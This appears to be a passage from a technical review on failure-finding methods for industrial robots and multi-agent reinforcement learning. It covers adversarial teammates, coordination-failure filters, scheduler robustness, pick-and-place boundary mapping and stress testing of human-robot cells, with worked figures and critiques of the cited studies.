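### Training teammates to cause failures

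Other vehicles can also cause problems. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) simulated a production line where four or eight agents share a 5-by-5 grid of machines. Each agent has four random tasks in two groups. It can do the tasks within a group in any order, but must finish one group before starting the next. It has 50 steps to finish its tasks and reach the exit.

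Conveyor belts connect the cells, and agents can pass one another only at a few hubs, so an agent in the wrong place blocks the rest. The team earns one point for each finished task and one for each agent that completes its list and reaches the exit. It loses 0.1 points per step for every agent that has not finished. Each agent knows only its own tasks but can see where the others are.

Ordinary training assumes that all teammates cooperate. To prepare teams for breakdowns and attacks, Phan and colleagues trained an adversary for each agent, whose reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. Before each episode, the method picks a fixed share of the agents at random and replaces them with their adversaries. With four agents and a share of one half, for example, agents 1 and 3 might be teamed with adversaries 2 and 4. Both sides learn from the same episode. Only the adversaries can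 tell who is on which side, so the normal agents learn not to rely blindly on anyone.

Random sampling keeps the number of networks manageable. In a team of eight with four adversaries, each normal agent can face

$$\binom{7}{4} = 35$$

different groups of failing teammates. Training a separate group of adversaries for each case would be impractical. The sampling method trains only eight agents and eight adversaries, and mixes them anew in every episode.

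### What the adversaries revealed

After training, the adversaries can test other teams. A tester stops all learning, replaces some members of the team under test with adversaries, and measures how many of the remaining agents finish. The tester needs no access to the agents' networks. Each new team takes little extra work to test, because the adversaries are already trained and can respond to what the team does, unlike a fixed list of obstacle positions.

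Phan and colleagues trained each kind of team 50 times, for 5,000 episodes per run. They then paired 50 randomly chosen teams with adversaries from other training runs and ran each pair for 100 episodes.

When adversaries controlled at least three quarters of a team that had trained only with cooperative partners, at most half of the remaining agents finished. This included teams of four trained with QMIX, which learns how to combine the agents' individual value estimates into one for the whole team, although nearly all of their agents were finishing by the end of training. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 82,000 experiments, likewise reports that policies tuned for cooperation often fail to cope with real-world uncertainty.

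Training with adversaries greatly helped teams of eight whose agents learned separately. These agents never finished when trained without adversaries, but when adversaries made up three quarters of the team in training, more than 60% finished even with at least half of the team hostile. However, agents trained with adversaries did worse among cooperative partners, apparently because they could not tell partners from adversaries and kept away from both.

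Phan and colleagues also compared the adversaries by flaw probability, the average share of normal agents that failed to finish. The best adversaries reached 0.67 in teams of four and 0.71 in teams of eight. Replacing teammates with agents that act at random gave the lowest values, which exceeded 0.5 only in teams of eight.

These figures are hard to interpret. In the random tests, half of the team acted at random, while the best adversaries made up three quarters of the team, so some of their advantage may come from their greater number. The averages also include teams that fail even without adversaries. One of the six kinds of team in the eight-agent average never finished under any conditions, which adds 1/6, or about 0.17, to every adversary's score. Excluding that kind of team would lower the best score from 0.71 to about 0.65.

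The most important problem is that some of the failures may have been unavoidable. Adversaries drive up to other agents to block their way, and several of them may be able to close every route to a machine. Phan and colleagues consider the case with a single normal agent theoretically solvable in most systems, but unlike Gabor and colleagues, who checked their layouts, they do not check whether individual episodes are solvable.

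The adversaries also behave unlike most broken-down vehicles. A vehicle with a flat battery stops where it is and does not pursue the others. The results show how a team copes with something close to the worst case, but do not estimate how often it would fail in normal operation. Phan and colleagues state that their method cannot verify a team, since a team that passes may still have faults. The share of adversaries also stayed fixed during each training run. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues criticise earlier methods for fixing the number of changing agents and propose a successor called RADAR.

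### Failures without a saboteur

A team can also fail when every member works as trained. Suppose two robots approach a single-lane passage from opposite ends. Each has learned that the other usually gives way, so both drive in and block each other. Either robot could have passed through on its own. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one that comes from incompatible choices between agents, not from one agent's inability to act well.

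In November 2026 they presented DisQ, a filter that looks for such failures before running the simulator. It applies to agents that each estimate the team's future reward. Since all agents receive the same reward, their estimates for the same situation should roughly agree. DisQ takes each agent's highest estimate at the start of the episode and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

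$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \right|$$

Here *oᵢ* is what agent *i* observes in state *s*. If three agents' expected scores are 12, 11 and 4 points, the differences are 1, 8 and 7, and *D* is 16. DisQ runs the test only if *D* exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold from 25 trial episodes so that about one starting situation in ten qualifies.

Gross and colleagues added the filter to random testing and to a genetic algorithm. They used four small benchmark tasks, none set in a factory. In one, a speaker has to direct a listener to the right landmark. In another, agents spread out to cover several landmarks without colliding. An episode counts as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% that random testing produces, so about 5% of random tests fail by definition. The table shows the share of executed tests that failed.

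| Task and training | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents covering landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents covering landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fighting zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

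In the speaker task, the genetic algorithm found 1,008 failures in 4,444 executed episodes with the DisQ filter, and 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes without it. The filter is therefore useful when simulation is slow, but with a fast simulator, a tester would find more failures by running every episode.

The third row shows that the filter can also do harm. It removed most of the failures that the genetic algorithm would have found, and random testing did worse with the filter than without it. In the zombie game, 85% of the failures of agents with a shared network produced no large disagreement at any step, so they could not have been found using this signal.

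When two separately trained agents covered landmarks, 22% of the failures showed a large disagreement at the start, and another 59% showed one only later in the episode. Gross and colleagues suggest monitoring the disagreement during the run, which would catch more failures but require simulation.

They also acknowledge that low reward does not distinguish coordination failures from failures by one agent. To see how closely low reward and coordination failures are related, they counted collisions between the two separately trained agents. Collisions occurred in 48% of the failed episodes and 22% of the others.

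In Phan and colleagues' production line, the agents that learned separately have the kind of value estimates DisQ needs. A tester would have to interpret disagreements between these estimates carefully, because each agent sees only its own tasks. An agent with easy tasks may expect more reward than one with hard tasks, even if the two coordinate perfectly.

### Learned job shop schedulers

Hardly any published work seems to search for a learned job shop scheduler's worst cases. Researchers usually test these agents on random instances or ones from standard collections. For example, Vasudevan (2026), in *Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling*, used unseen instances of up to 30 jobs and 30 machines and measured the optimality gap, which is how far a schedule exceeds the best possible or best known one. Tests described as robustness checks often don't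 search for worst cases either. The robustness analysis in *RESCHED* (2026) repeats the training with several random seeds, which tests the training procedure rather than the finished scheduler.

Some studies add random errors to the processing times. *SLAB* (2026) presents a learned scheduler for factories that prefabricate building modules, and compares it with a simple rule that always starts the shortest operation first. The tests multiplied every processing time by a random factor, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 at the highest level of error. The learned scheduler still outperformed the rule on average at every level.

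Independent errors of this kind largely cancel out. Suppose a schedule has 100 operations of equal length, and each length is multiplied by its own random factor, drawn uniformly between 0.7 and 1.3. Each operation's length then has a standard deviation of 0.3/√3, or about 17%, but the total work has a standard deviation of only 1.7%. The experiments on another learned scheduler in *BOLT* (2026) are consistent with this. With errors of up to 30% and no replanning, its schedules took only 1.7% longer for 50 modules and 2.5% longer for 80. A guided search could instead put all the delays on the few operations that determine the finishing time.

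Even without errors, the *SLAB* scheduler produced a longer schedule than the simple rule for 21 of 100 orders. A search could start from those 21 orders, change them slightly and keep the changes that increase the difference. Every such order would be a valid test because the simple rule did better on it. The search would reveal more if it compared the learned scheduler with a stronger method. In the *BOLT* experiments, a genetic algorithm that used ten seconds of computing for each re-plan beat the learned scheduler on every instance with random errors, by 5.8% to 7.2% on average.

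The main obstacle is the test oracle. A late finish is a failure only if a better schedule exists, and finding the best schedule for a large instance is very hard. The reference results in *RESCHED* come from a conventional solver with a limit of one hour per instance. At that rate, a search with 1,000 candidates could take 1,000 hours for the oracle alone.

*A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (2022) offers a way around this and is the closest existing work. It searches for hard instances for several kinds of solver, including schedulers for tasks that must run in a certain order. The search changes an instance only in ways that cannot make the best solution worse. If the solver's result then gets worse, it must be further from the best solution than before, even though nobody has calculated the best solution.

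For example, a scheduler might produce a schedule that completes an order in 104 hours. The search then drops the requirement that one task wait for another. Every schedule that worked before still works, so the best possible time cannot have increased. If the scheduler's new schedule takes 112 hours, the gap between its time and the best possible time has grown by at least 8 hours.

The same reasoning would work in a classical job shop. Shortening an operation never makes the best possible finishing time later, because the machine could stand idle for the time saved. If a learned scheduler finishes much later after such a change, it has a fault. This is a metamorphic test, like the one in which doubled gravity should make a spacecraft use more thrust. The size of the delay could serve as the fitness function. The test would need changes for factories like those in *SLAB* and *BOLT*, where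 rules about waiting times between operations can make an early finish a problem.

So far, researchers have mainly used hard scheduling instances for training. In *Curriculum Learning in Job Shop Scheduling using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent that trained on the hardest instances first produced 3% shorter schedules, which resembles the exam effect in the factory grid.

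## Robot arms picking parts: mapping where the controller fails

In the factory grid, picking up an item is a single action that works whenever the robot stands in the right cell. A real arm has to grip the part, lift it without letting it slip and put it down in the right place, and its success depends on the part's weight, friction and shape. Engineers program many such arms by hand. Other arms run policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, by reinforcement learning, or by both in turn. According to *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), imitation often overfits the demonstrations and reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data, so developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to refine a policy that already works. Much of the testing work on picking concerns hand-written or imitation-trained controllers, so its failure rates do not apply to reinforcement-learned agents, although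 its methods may suit them.

### Two rounds of sampling

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested a hand-written pick-and-place controller. Failures were easy to find, so the aim was to map the conditions in which the controller works. The main experiments varied eight quantities in simulations of a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 1.2 |
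| Mass of the object | 0.05 to 2 kg |
| Offset of its centre of mass | 0 to 0.4 |
| Size | 2 to 12 cm |
| Error in the arm's joint positions | 0 to 0.04 rad |
| Obstacles | 0 to 5 |
| Shape | box, cylinder, sphere or irregular |
| Placement | several positions and angles |

A run succeeds if the object comes to rest within 3 cm of its target in 15 seconds. It fails if the gripper misses or drops the object, the arm hits something else, or time runs out.

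The first stage uses Latin hypercube sampling to spread 10,000 runs over all the ranges. This method divides each continuous range into as many slices as there are runs and takes one value from each. The second stage looks for the boundary between success and failure. Kim cut each of the five continuous ranges into ten bins, calculated the success rate in each bin, and kept those with rates between 30% and 70%. Another 10,000 runs then covered only the ranges that these bins span. The reasoning is that a test is most informative when its result is hard to predict. A test with an even chance of success yields one bit of information, compared with 0.29 bits at a 95% chance.

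Kim also tested three arms with suction grippers, using hand-written controllers and a shorter list of quantities.

| Arm and sample | Runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, first stage | 10,000 | 66.7% |
| Franka, second stage | 10,000 | 36.1% |
| UR5e, suction | 10,000 | 25.7% |
| UR10e, suction | 10,000 | 38.4% |
| UR3e, suction | 10,000 | 90.4% |

These rates apply only to the ranges chosen for the tests, which do not match those of any factory. The UR5e tests also left out friction, size, shape and centre of mass, so they do not show that the UR5e is the better arm. The UR3e reaches only half a metre, about the distance to the centre of the workspace, so many of its failures may come from invalid tests in which the object was out of reach.

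The second stage can misplace the boundary because a bin's success rate averages over everything else that varies. For example, a friction bin can show 50% success because light objects always succeed in it and heavy ones always fail, even though the outcome under each condition is certain. Kim reports that the second stage covered 31.1% of the transition zone and calls this a moderate improvement, but also says that uniform sampling within the same ranges should cover about 40%.

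### Reading a failure probability from the fitted model

Kim fitted a logistic regression to all 20,000 Franka runs. This standard model turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. In the version with only friction μ and mass *m* in kilograms, the probability of success *P* follows from

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -1.469 + 3.691\,\mu - 0.419\,m - 1.400\,\mu m$$

The last term means that extra friction helps less when the object is heavy. For a part that weighs 0.5 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the sum is

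$$-1.469 + 1.846 - 0.210 - 0.350 = -0.183$$

so *P* = 1/(1 + e^0.183) = 0.45, and the arm fails 55% of the time. If rubber pads on the fingers raise the friction to 0.8, the sum becomes 0.714 and the failure probability falls to 33%.

Setting *P* to one half gives the boundary, the friction at which the arm succeeds in half its attempts:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

The boundary is at a friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object. For a 1 kg object, Kim's text gives 0.62, but the formula gives 0.82. The model predicts that 61% of attempts to pick the 1 kg object would fail at 0.62. Above about 1.4 kg, the boundary exceeds the highest friction tested.

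Kim's advice for operators has a similar problem. It sets separate limits on friction (above 0.49) and mass (below 0.94 kg), although the two interact in the model. With both values at their limits, the predicted failure probability is 67%. Kim also advises keeping the joint error below 0.01 rad, which should lower this figure, but the formula includes only friction and mass, so it can't be used to calculate by how much. A 50% boundary is also lenient, because Kim's own test for deployment requires at least 92% success. According to the formula, the arm reaches that level only with objects lighter than about 250 g, even at the highest friction.

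The probabilities also depend on how Kim chose the tests. The formula averages over joint error, size and the other quantities as they occurred in the two samples, and half of the runs came from the deliberately narrowed sample. Importance weights like those in the race-track experiments could correct for this, but only if the tester knew how often each condition occurs in the factory.

There is little evidence that the second stage improves the model. Kim measured the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. The AUC was 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both. But Kim gives the same figure of 0.754 for 20,000 uniform runs as for the 10,000 runs of the first stage, and the figure for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate. A fair comparison would use 20,000 runs for every method and score all the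 models on the same new tests.

Kim also ran seven models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Models of this type learn mainly by imitation. None of the seven completed any of 68 scenarios, even with standard objects and lighting, while the hand-written controller completed all of them. (The abstract gives different figures, 30.9% for one of the models and 94% for the controller.) One model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of runs in another simulator after fine-tuning. The results show how badly these models perform after a change of simulator, but they can't be used to map the boundary between success and failure because none of the models ever succeeded.

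### Separating errors of vision from errors of control

The controller in the main ROBOGATE experiments does not have to find the object in a camera image. In practice, an arm can fail because it misjudges where the part is or because it handles the part badly, and these failures need different fixes. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes MARTENS, a testing method that distinguishes between the two kinds of failure.

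The robot moves three cardboard boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. An image-recognition network, YOLOv8, reports the centre and angle of each box, and a hand-written program moves the arm. The network learned from 1,200 labelled synthetic images, and no part of the system used reinforcement learning. Each test sets the position and angle of the three boxes and the brightness of the light. The test fails if the arm places a box more than 5 degrees from its target angle or more than half the box's size from its target position.

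The simulator knows where every box really is. The genetic algorithm uses this in its fitness function and searches for large errors by the network:

$$F = 0.5\,\frac{\text{largest position error}}{1\text{ cm}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{largest angle error}}{1^\circ}$$

If the network's largest errors during a test are 2 cm and 4 degrees, the test scores 3. MARTENS also uses these errors to classify failures. It attributes a failure to vision if the network's estimate was off by more than 1 cm or 5 degrees, and to control otherwise.

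Humeniuk and colleagues tested one arm with a suction gripper and one with a two-fingered gripper. They ran about 1,100 tests per arm with each method, and each test took roughly five minutes.

| Arm and search | Failures | Vision | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction, random | 532 | 510 | 22 |
| Suction, genetic | 794 | 782 | 12 |
| Two fingers, random | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Two fingers, genetic | 34 | 12 | 22 |

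The genetic algorithm found about 50% more failures than random testing with the suction gripper and 26% more with the two-fingered one. The second figure reflects only seven extra failures, which could easily be due to chance. With the suction gripper, almost half of the random tests already failed, so the larger gain again comes from a system whose failures were easy to find without a search. The genetic algorithm also found fewer control failures than random testing with that gripper, because its fitness function rewards only vision errors. To find control failures, a tester would need another score, such as the smallest clearance between the gripper and the neighbouring boxes.

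The sorting rule appears to attribute many vision failures to control. The search had attributed 74 failures to control, but when Humeniuk and colleagues retrained the network on images from the failed tests and replayed those tests, only four still failed. Better vision had evidently removed most of the 74, probably because a 9 mm error counts as acceptable but can still make a tight grip fail. A stricter method would rerun each failure with the true box positions instead of the network's estimates, then attribute it to vision if it disappeared and to control if it remained. Because the network had trained on images from the replayed tests, their success is weak evidence about new scenes.

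The remaining failures occurred either because the arm shook before releasing a box or because the boxes stood too close together for the two-fingered gripper. Retraining the network cannot fix either problem. Engineers at Sycodal, the company that took part in the study, suggested speeding up the conveyor to separate the boxes or pushing a box aside before picking it.

When an ordinary program controls the arm, the search for failures can also use the program's code. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a tester called Alice reads the control program, looks for weaknesses and proposes changes to the scene. Of all the scenes Alice proposed, 44.8% made the program fail at least two of three trials, compared with 4.0% of random scenes. The figure was 25.3% for a version of Alice that saw only recordings of the arm's movements. These control programs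 were not produced by reinforcement learning, and a neural network has no such readable code.

### Plug shapes that defeat a reinforcement-learned policy

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang et al., 2025) reports the strongest recent search for failures in a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning. The agent it tests pushes a USB plug into a socket. The agent's training followed the method in *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin et al., 2023), which teaches assembly tasks by reinforcement learning in simulation and then transfers the policy to a real arm. The agent observes the arm's joints and the socket's position, but not the plug's shape.

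The search varies that shape. A person or a language model that can interpret images chooses "handle" points on the surface for the search to move, and "anchor" points that stay fixed. Anchors on the connector head preserve the part that enters the socket. The search then repeats these steps ten times:

1. It makes ten candidate shapes by moving about half of the handle points in each one at random.
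2. It bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow the handles.
3. The agent attempts 128 insertions with each shape, from varied starting positions.
4. The shapes with the lowest success rates become the starting point for the next round.

Testers can limit the average distance the handles move. If the average is 3 mm and the limit is 2 mm, the search shrinks every movement to two thirds of its length, which makes the deformation smaller but keeps its directions the same.

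Goel and colleagues printed two of the shapes and tried each 40 times on a real arm. For each shape, they also trained a separate copy of the policy further on both that shape and the original plug.

| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | After further training, simulation | After further training, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% | 87.5% and 96% | 85% and 95% |
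| First shape | 25% | 22.5% | 87.8% | 90% |
| Second shape | 45% | 55% | 93.8% | 82.5% |

The real trials are the best evidence here that a simulated search found a genuine fault. The arm recovered after training, which shows that it can insert both plugs and that the tests are valid. However, the policy trained on the first shape failed with the original plug in 12.5% of simulated trials, up from 4%. Goel and colleagues describe performance on the original plug as preserved, but this increase is larger than chance would usually produce in 128 trials.

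The search was not compared with random shapes for this insertion policy. It was compared with them for Contact-GraspNet, a pre-trained grasping network that predicts where to grip and did not learn by reinforcement learning. With the same choice of handles, the search cut Contact-GraspNet's success by 76% on average and random deformation cut it by 65%. Random shapes might therefore also have found serious failures of the insertion policy. The results also do not give a failure rate for a factory, which would require knowing how much real plugs vary.

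### What simulated contact leaves out

The agreement between simulation and the real arm is reassuring for the two printed plugs, but contact is among the hardest things to simulate. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced many apparent failures of robot policies to the simulator. In one run, the arm places a can correctly in a basket and lets go. Within one simulation step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot is not touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure.

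The cause is a fixed threshold in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. For small pieces of a thin wall, the engine can report an overlap where the objects do not touch. The typical false overlap was 21.5 mm, and PhysX removes the whole of it in one step of 4 ms:

$$\frac{0.0215\text{ m}}{0.004\text{ s}} \approx 5.4\text{ m/s}$$

Such errors occurred in 40 of the 44 failures of one policy, LingBot-VA, on five tasks with thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA predicts future video along with its actions, and models like it learn mainly from recorded demonstrations. The benchmark's hand-written controller failed in the same way. With the threshold corrected, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs instead of 89. The errors can also produce false successes, because a can that flies up sometimes lands back in the basket.

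A guided search could make this problem worse. It keeps the tests that lead to failure, so it might fill its list with positions near thin walls and report them as faults in the policy. Rerunning each failure in another engine would expose many of these false reports. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, it flew out in 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in the MuJoCo engine.

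Goel and colleagues also searched for cabinet shapes that defeat a reinforcement-learned drawer-opening policy. The shapes they found reduced how far the policy opened the drawer by 98.9%. This result needs particular caution because their PhysX simulation let overlapping bodies separate at up to 1,000 m/s, and they did not repeat the test on a real drawer.

Simplified grippers can hide failures as well. In ROBOGATE, the suction gripper forms a rigid joint with any object it touches, so it can never drop one. All 2,568 failures of the UR5e were therefore missed grasps, and the absence of drops is not evidence that suction is safe. The Sycodal engineers mention insufficient air pressure as a practical problem with suction grippers, which a rigid joint cannot reproduce.

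Part variation is just as simplified. Kim varies mass and size independently and acknowledges that they are not independent in real parts. At the extreme, a 2 cm cube weighing 2 kg would be about eleven times as dense as osmium, the densest metal. ROBOGATE found that shape had no significant effect on the hand-written controller, but it tested only four kinds of shape, so this finding does not cover small deformations like those of the plugs. MARTENS converts image positions into arm coordinates perfectly, so its simulation cannot produce failures caused by a badly calibrated camera.

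The test oracle, the program that decides whether a simulated arm has completed its task, can be wrong even when the physics is right. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) reports an audit of these programs. Some accepted failed attempts and others rejected successful ones, and repairing them changed the reported success rates. In the USB task, the plug must end within 3 mm of the correct height, and four marked points must be within 15 cm of their targets on average. Unless the 15 cm limit is a misprint, it is wider than the plug and excludes almost nothing.

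Recordings of real failures do not depend on simulated contact, but there are few of them. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts with 35 failed attempts by a two-armed robot to pick up, hand over and stack reels of electronic parts. It uses a learned video model to transfer the failed movements into recordings of successful attempts. A failure detector trained with 75 of these clips caught 33 of 36 real failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real recordings alone. The method does not search for new faults, and the video model can also get contact wrong. The researchers discarded about 10% of the generated industrial clips as unsuitable.

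## People working beside robots: searching over human behaviour

The searches for failures in robot arms varied the parts, the light and the position of objects. When a person works beside a robot, the danger also depends on what that person does, so a search can vary human behaviour instead. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built searches that control a simulated worker to find behaviour that leads to dangerous contact with an industrial robot.

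The robots and safety systems tested in this research were conventional. In a 2023 study, the simulated worker learned by reinforcement learning, but the robot ran an ordinary predictive controller. The method treats the robot as a black box, so it could test a learned controller in the same way. The work also shows how a search for hazards to people can go wrong.

### A robot cell with planted flaws

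*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) starts with a cell in which a robot moves parts between the two sides of a table. Fences close off most of the cell. Workers can enter through a laser scanner's field or a light curtain, and both devices send the robot a stop signal. The cell must prevent any contact between a worker and the robot while the robot is moving.

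If the scanner and brakes together need half a second to stop the robot, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in that time. The scanner therefore has to detect the worker at least 0.8 metres before the robot comes within reach.

The researchers planted one flaw in each of three versions of the cell. In one they made the scanner field too narrow, in another they moved the robot so that its elbow stuck out into a maintenance bay, and in the third they removed part of the fence. This makes the evaluation clearer, because a search that finds nothing has certainly missed something. The falsification of the learned reactor controllers had no known flaws to check the search against.

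The simulated worker combines one of five walking movements with one of six upper-body movements, which gives 30 actions. An episode has eight actions, so there are 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible sequences. Each action lasts 0.2 seconds, so the worker can walk at most about 2.6 metres in an episode. The result therefore depends heavily on where the worker starts. Huck and colleagues chose a starting point at the same end of the cell as the flaw, arguing that a user would also pick sensible starting points. A user who does not know where the flaw is would have to repeat the search from several places.

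### Adaptive stress testing

The search method came from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how its developers looked for the most likely path to a near collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Their results contributed to the system's certification. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the general procedure, in which the search is itself a reinforcement learning problem:

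1. The search chooses an action for the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's next step.
2. The simulator carries out the action and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the action and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search turns both into a reward, which guides its choices in later episodes.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions. A search can therefore reward likely sequences by adding up logarithms:

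$$\log P(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision either by stumbling once, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or by taking five odd steps in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The five steps together have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the search ranks the stumble higher.

With this reward, the search may learn to take only likely actions and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for tasks in which rewards are hard to find. In simulations of a car and a crossing pedestrian, it found failures without using the distance between the two as a guide, in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods found none.

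Huck and colleagues left likelihood out of the reward because they wanted to find even improbable hazards. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, Huck's doctoral thesis (2024), adds a practical reason. A model of how likely workers are to do each thing needs a lot of data and is valid only for the task the data came from. Without such a model, the search can show that an accident is possible but not how often it would happen. The safety standard ISO 12100 defines risk by both probability and severity, so human experts still have to assess the risk of each hazard the search finds.

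### Monte Carlo tree search

The 2020 study used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the action sequences it has tried. The root is the starting situation, each branch is an action, and each branching point is the situation that the actions so far have produced. An episode proceeds as follows:

1. From the root, the search repeatedly follows the most promising branch until it reaches a situation with an untried action.
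2. It tries that action and adds the new situation to the tree.
3. The worker performs random actions for the rest of the episode.
4. The search includes the episode's score in the average of every branch it followed.

The usual rule for the most promising branch adds a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried:

$$U(a) = \bar r_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here *r̄ₐ* is the average score of the episodes that took branch *a*, *nₐ* is the number of those episodes, *N* is the number of episodes that reached this situation, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. The invented tree below has three branches at the root after 12 episodes, with *c* = 0.5.

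| First action | Episodes | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 6 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Turn left | 4 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Lean forward | 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The search follows "walk forward". From there it has already tried walking on and turning left, but not leaning forward, so it tries that next. During the random actions that follow, the robot arm passes close to the worker's head and the episode scores 0.90. This raises the average for "walk forward" to 0.47, so the search will choose it again. If the next three episodes starting with "walk forward" had each scored only 0.40, the bonus would have shifted the search to "lean forward".

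The search identifies each situation by the sequence of actions taken since the start, so it does not need to read the simulator's internal state. This works only if the same actions always lead to the same result. For simulators with random events and hidden states, *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses a variant in which the search controls the seed of the random-number generator.

### Scoring how dangerous a moment is

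Contacts are rare in a cell that is nearly safe, so the search needs a score for near misses. Huck and colleagues defined a safety index from the distance *d* between worker and robot and the speed *v* of the robot's fastest joint:

$$c_S = (d^2 + 1)\,e^{-v}$$

The search receives 1/*c_S* after each action and loses *c_S* at the end of an episode without contact. The reward is 1.36 when the worker is one metre from a joint moving at 1 m/s, and 2.69 at 10 centimetres. However, the score also gives some encouragement to harmless behaviour, because touching a stopped robot gives a reward of 1, which is more than the 0.82 for standing a metre from a joint moving at 0.5 m/s.

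The thesis uses a measure that avoids this:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \le v_{crit} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if } v > v_{crit} \text{ and } d > 0 \\ 1 + F/F_{max} & \text{if } v > v_{crit} \text{ and } d = 0 \end{cases}$$

A robot moving slower than *v_crit* (for example, 0.25 m/s) scores zero. In a contact, *F* is the estimated force and *F_max* is the force permitted for that part of the body, which is lower for the face than for the hands. A robot moving faster than *v_crit* one metre from the person scores 0.37, and a contact at half the permitted force scores 1.5. An episode's score is the highest value reached at any moment.

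### Results against random search

In the three cells with planted flaws, Huck and colleagues compared random actions with two versions of tree search. The second version commits to the best action after a number of episodes and continues from there. Each method had ten runs of up to 200 episodes. The table shows how many runs found the flaw and the average number of episodes per run, counting an unsuccessful run as 200.

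| Planted flaw | Random actions | Tree search | Tree search that commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner field too narrow | 3 of 10, 167 episodes | 10 of 10, 70 episodes | 10 of 10, 50 episodes |
| Robot reaches into maintenance bay | 3 of 10, 150 episodes | 8 of 10, 63 episodes | 9 of 10, 80 episodes |
| Part of the fence missing | 8 of 10, 81 episodes | 10 of 10, 35 episodes | 10 of 10, 38 episodes |

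The averages understate the difference because random runs often hit the limit. For the narrow scanner field, random actions caused three contacts in 1,668 episodes, or about one in 560. The missing fence was much easier to find, with random actions causing about one contact in 100 episodes.

Huck reports similar tests in six other cells, with up to 320 episodes per run. Random actions missed the hazard in 7 of 60 runs, and tree search missed it in 1 of 60. In three of the cells, random actions found the hazard in every run, but tree search found it sooner. In one of these three, tree search needed 25 episodes on average and random actions needed 71.

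The one hazard that tree search missed involved a pressure-sensitive mat in front of the robot. The mat was supposed to stop the robot when a worker approached, but it did not cover the sides. A worker who went round the left side could be hit with a force above the limit. The search instead settled on going round the right side, where the worker could touch only the robot's slow-moving base. The force of this contact was within the limit, but the contact still scored higher than any near miss.

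### Keeping the worker's behaviour plausible

A simulated worker could also cause accidents through movements that no person would make. The early studies limited only how far the body could move. In the 2020 cell, the worker could bend at most 55 degrees forward and 35 degrees sideways. The simulation did not move the worker's arms, but counted a contact whenever the robot entered the space they could reach. This is cautious because it counts a contact even if the worker's arms would be hanging down, away from the robot.

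Real jobs also restrict the order of actions. In one example from the thesis, a worker fetches a part, places it in front of a robot, returns to a control panel and starts the machine. The worker has ten possible actions, including pressing a button that overrides the laser scanner. There are 10¹² possible sequences of twelve actions, but many cannot occur, such as those in which the worker puts down a part before picking one up.

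Huck describes the permitted sequences with an automaton, a diagram of situations and the actions that lead from one to another. A variable *P* records whether the part is in storage (0), in the worker's hands (1) or at the robot (2). Picking up the part from storage requires *P* = 0 and changes it to 1, and putting it down at the robot requires *P* = 1 and changes it to 2. The automaton runs alongside the simulator and limits the tree search to the actions currently permitted. Parameters such as the walking speed and the exact spot where the worker puts the part vary at random within set limits.

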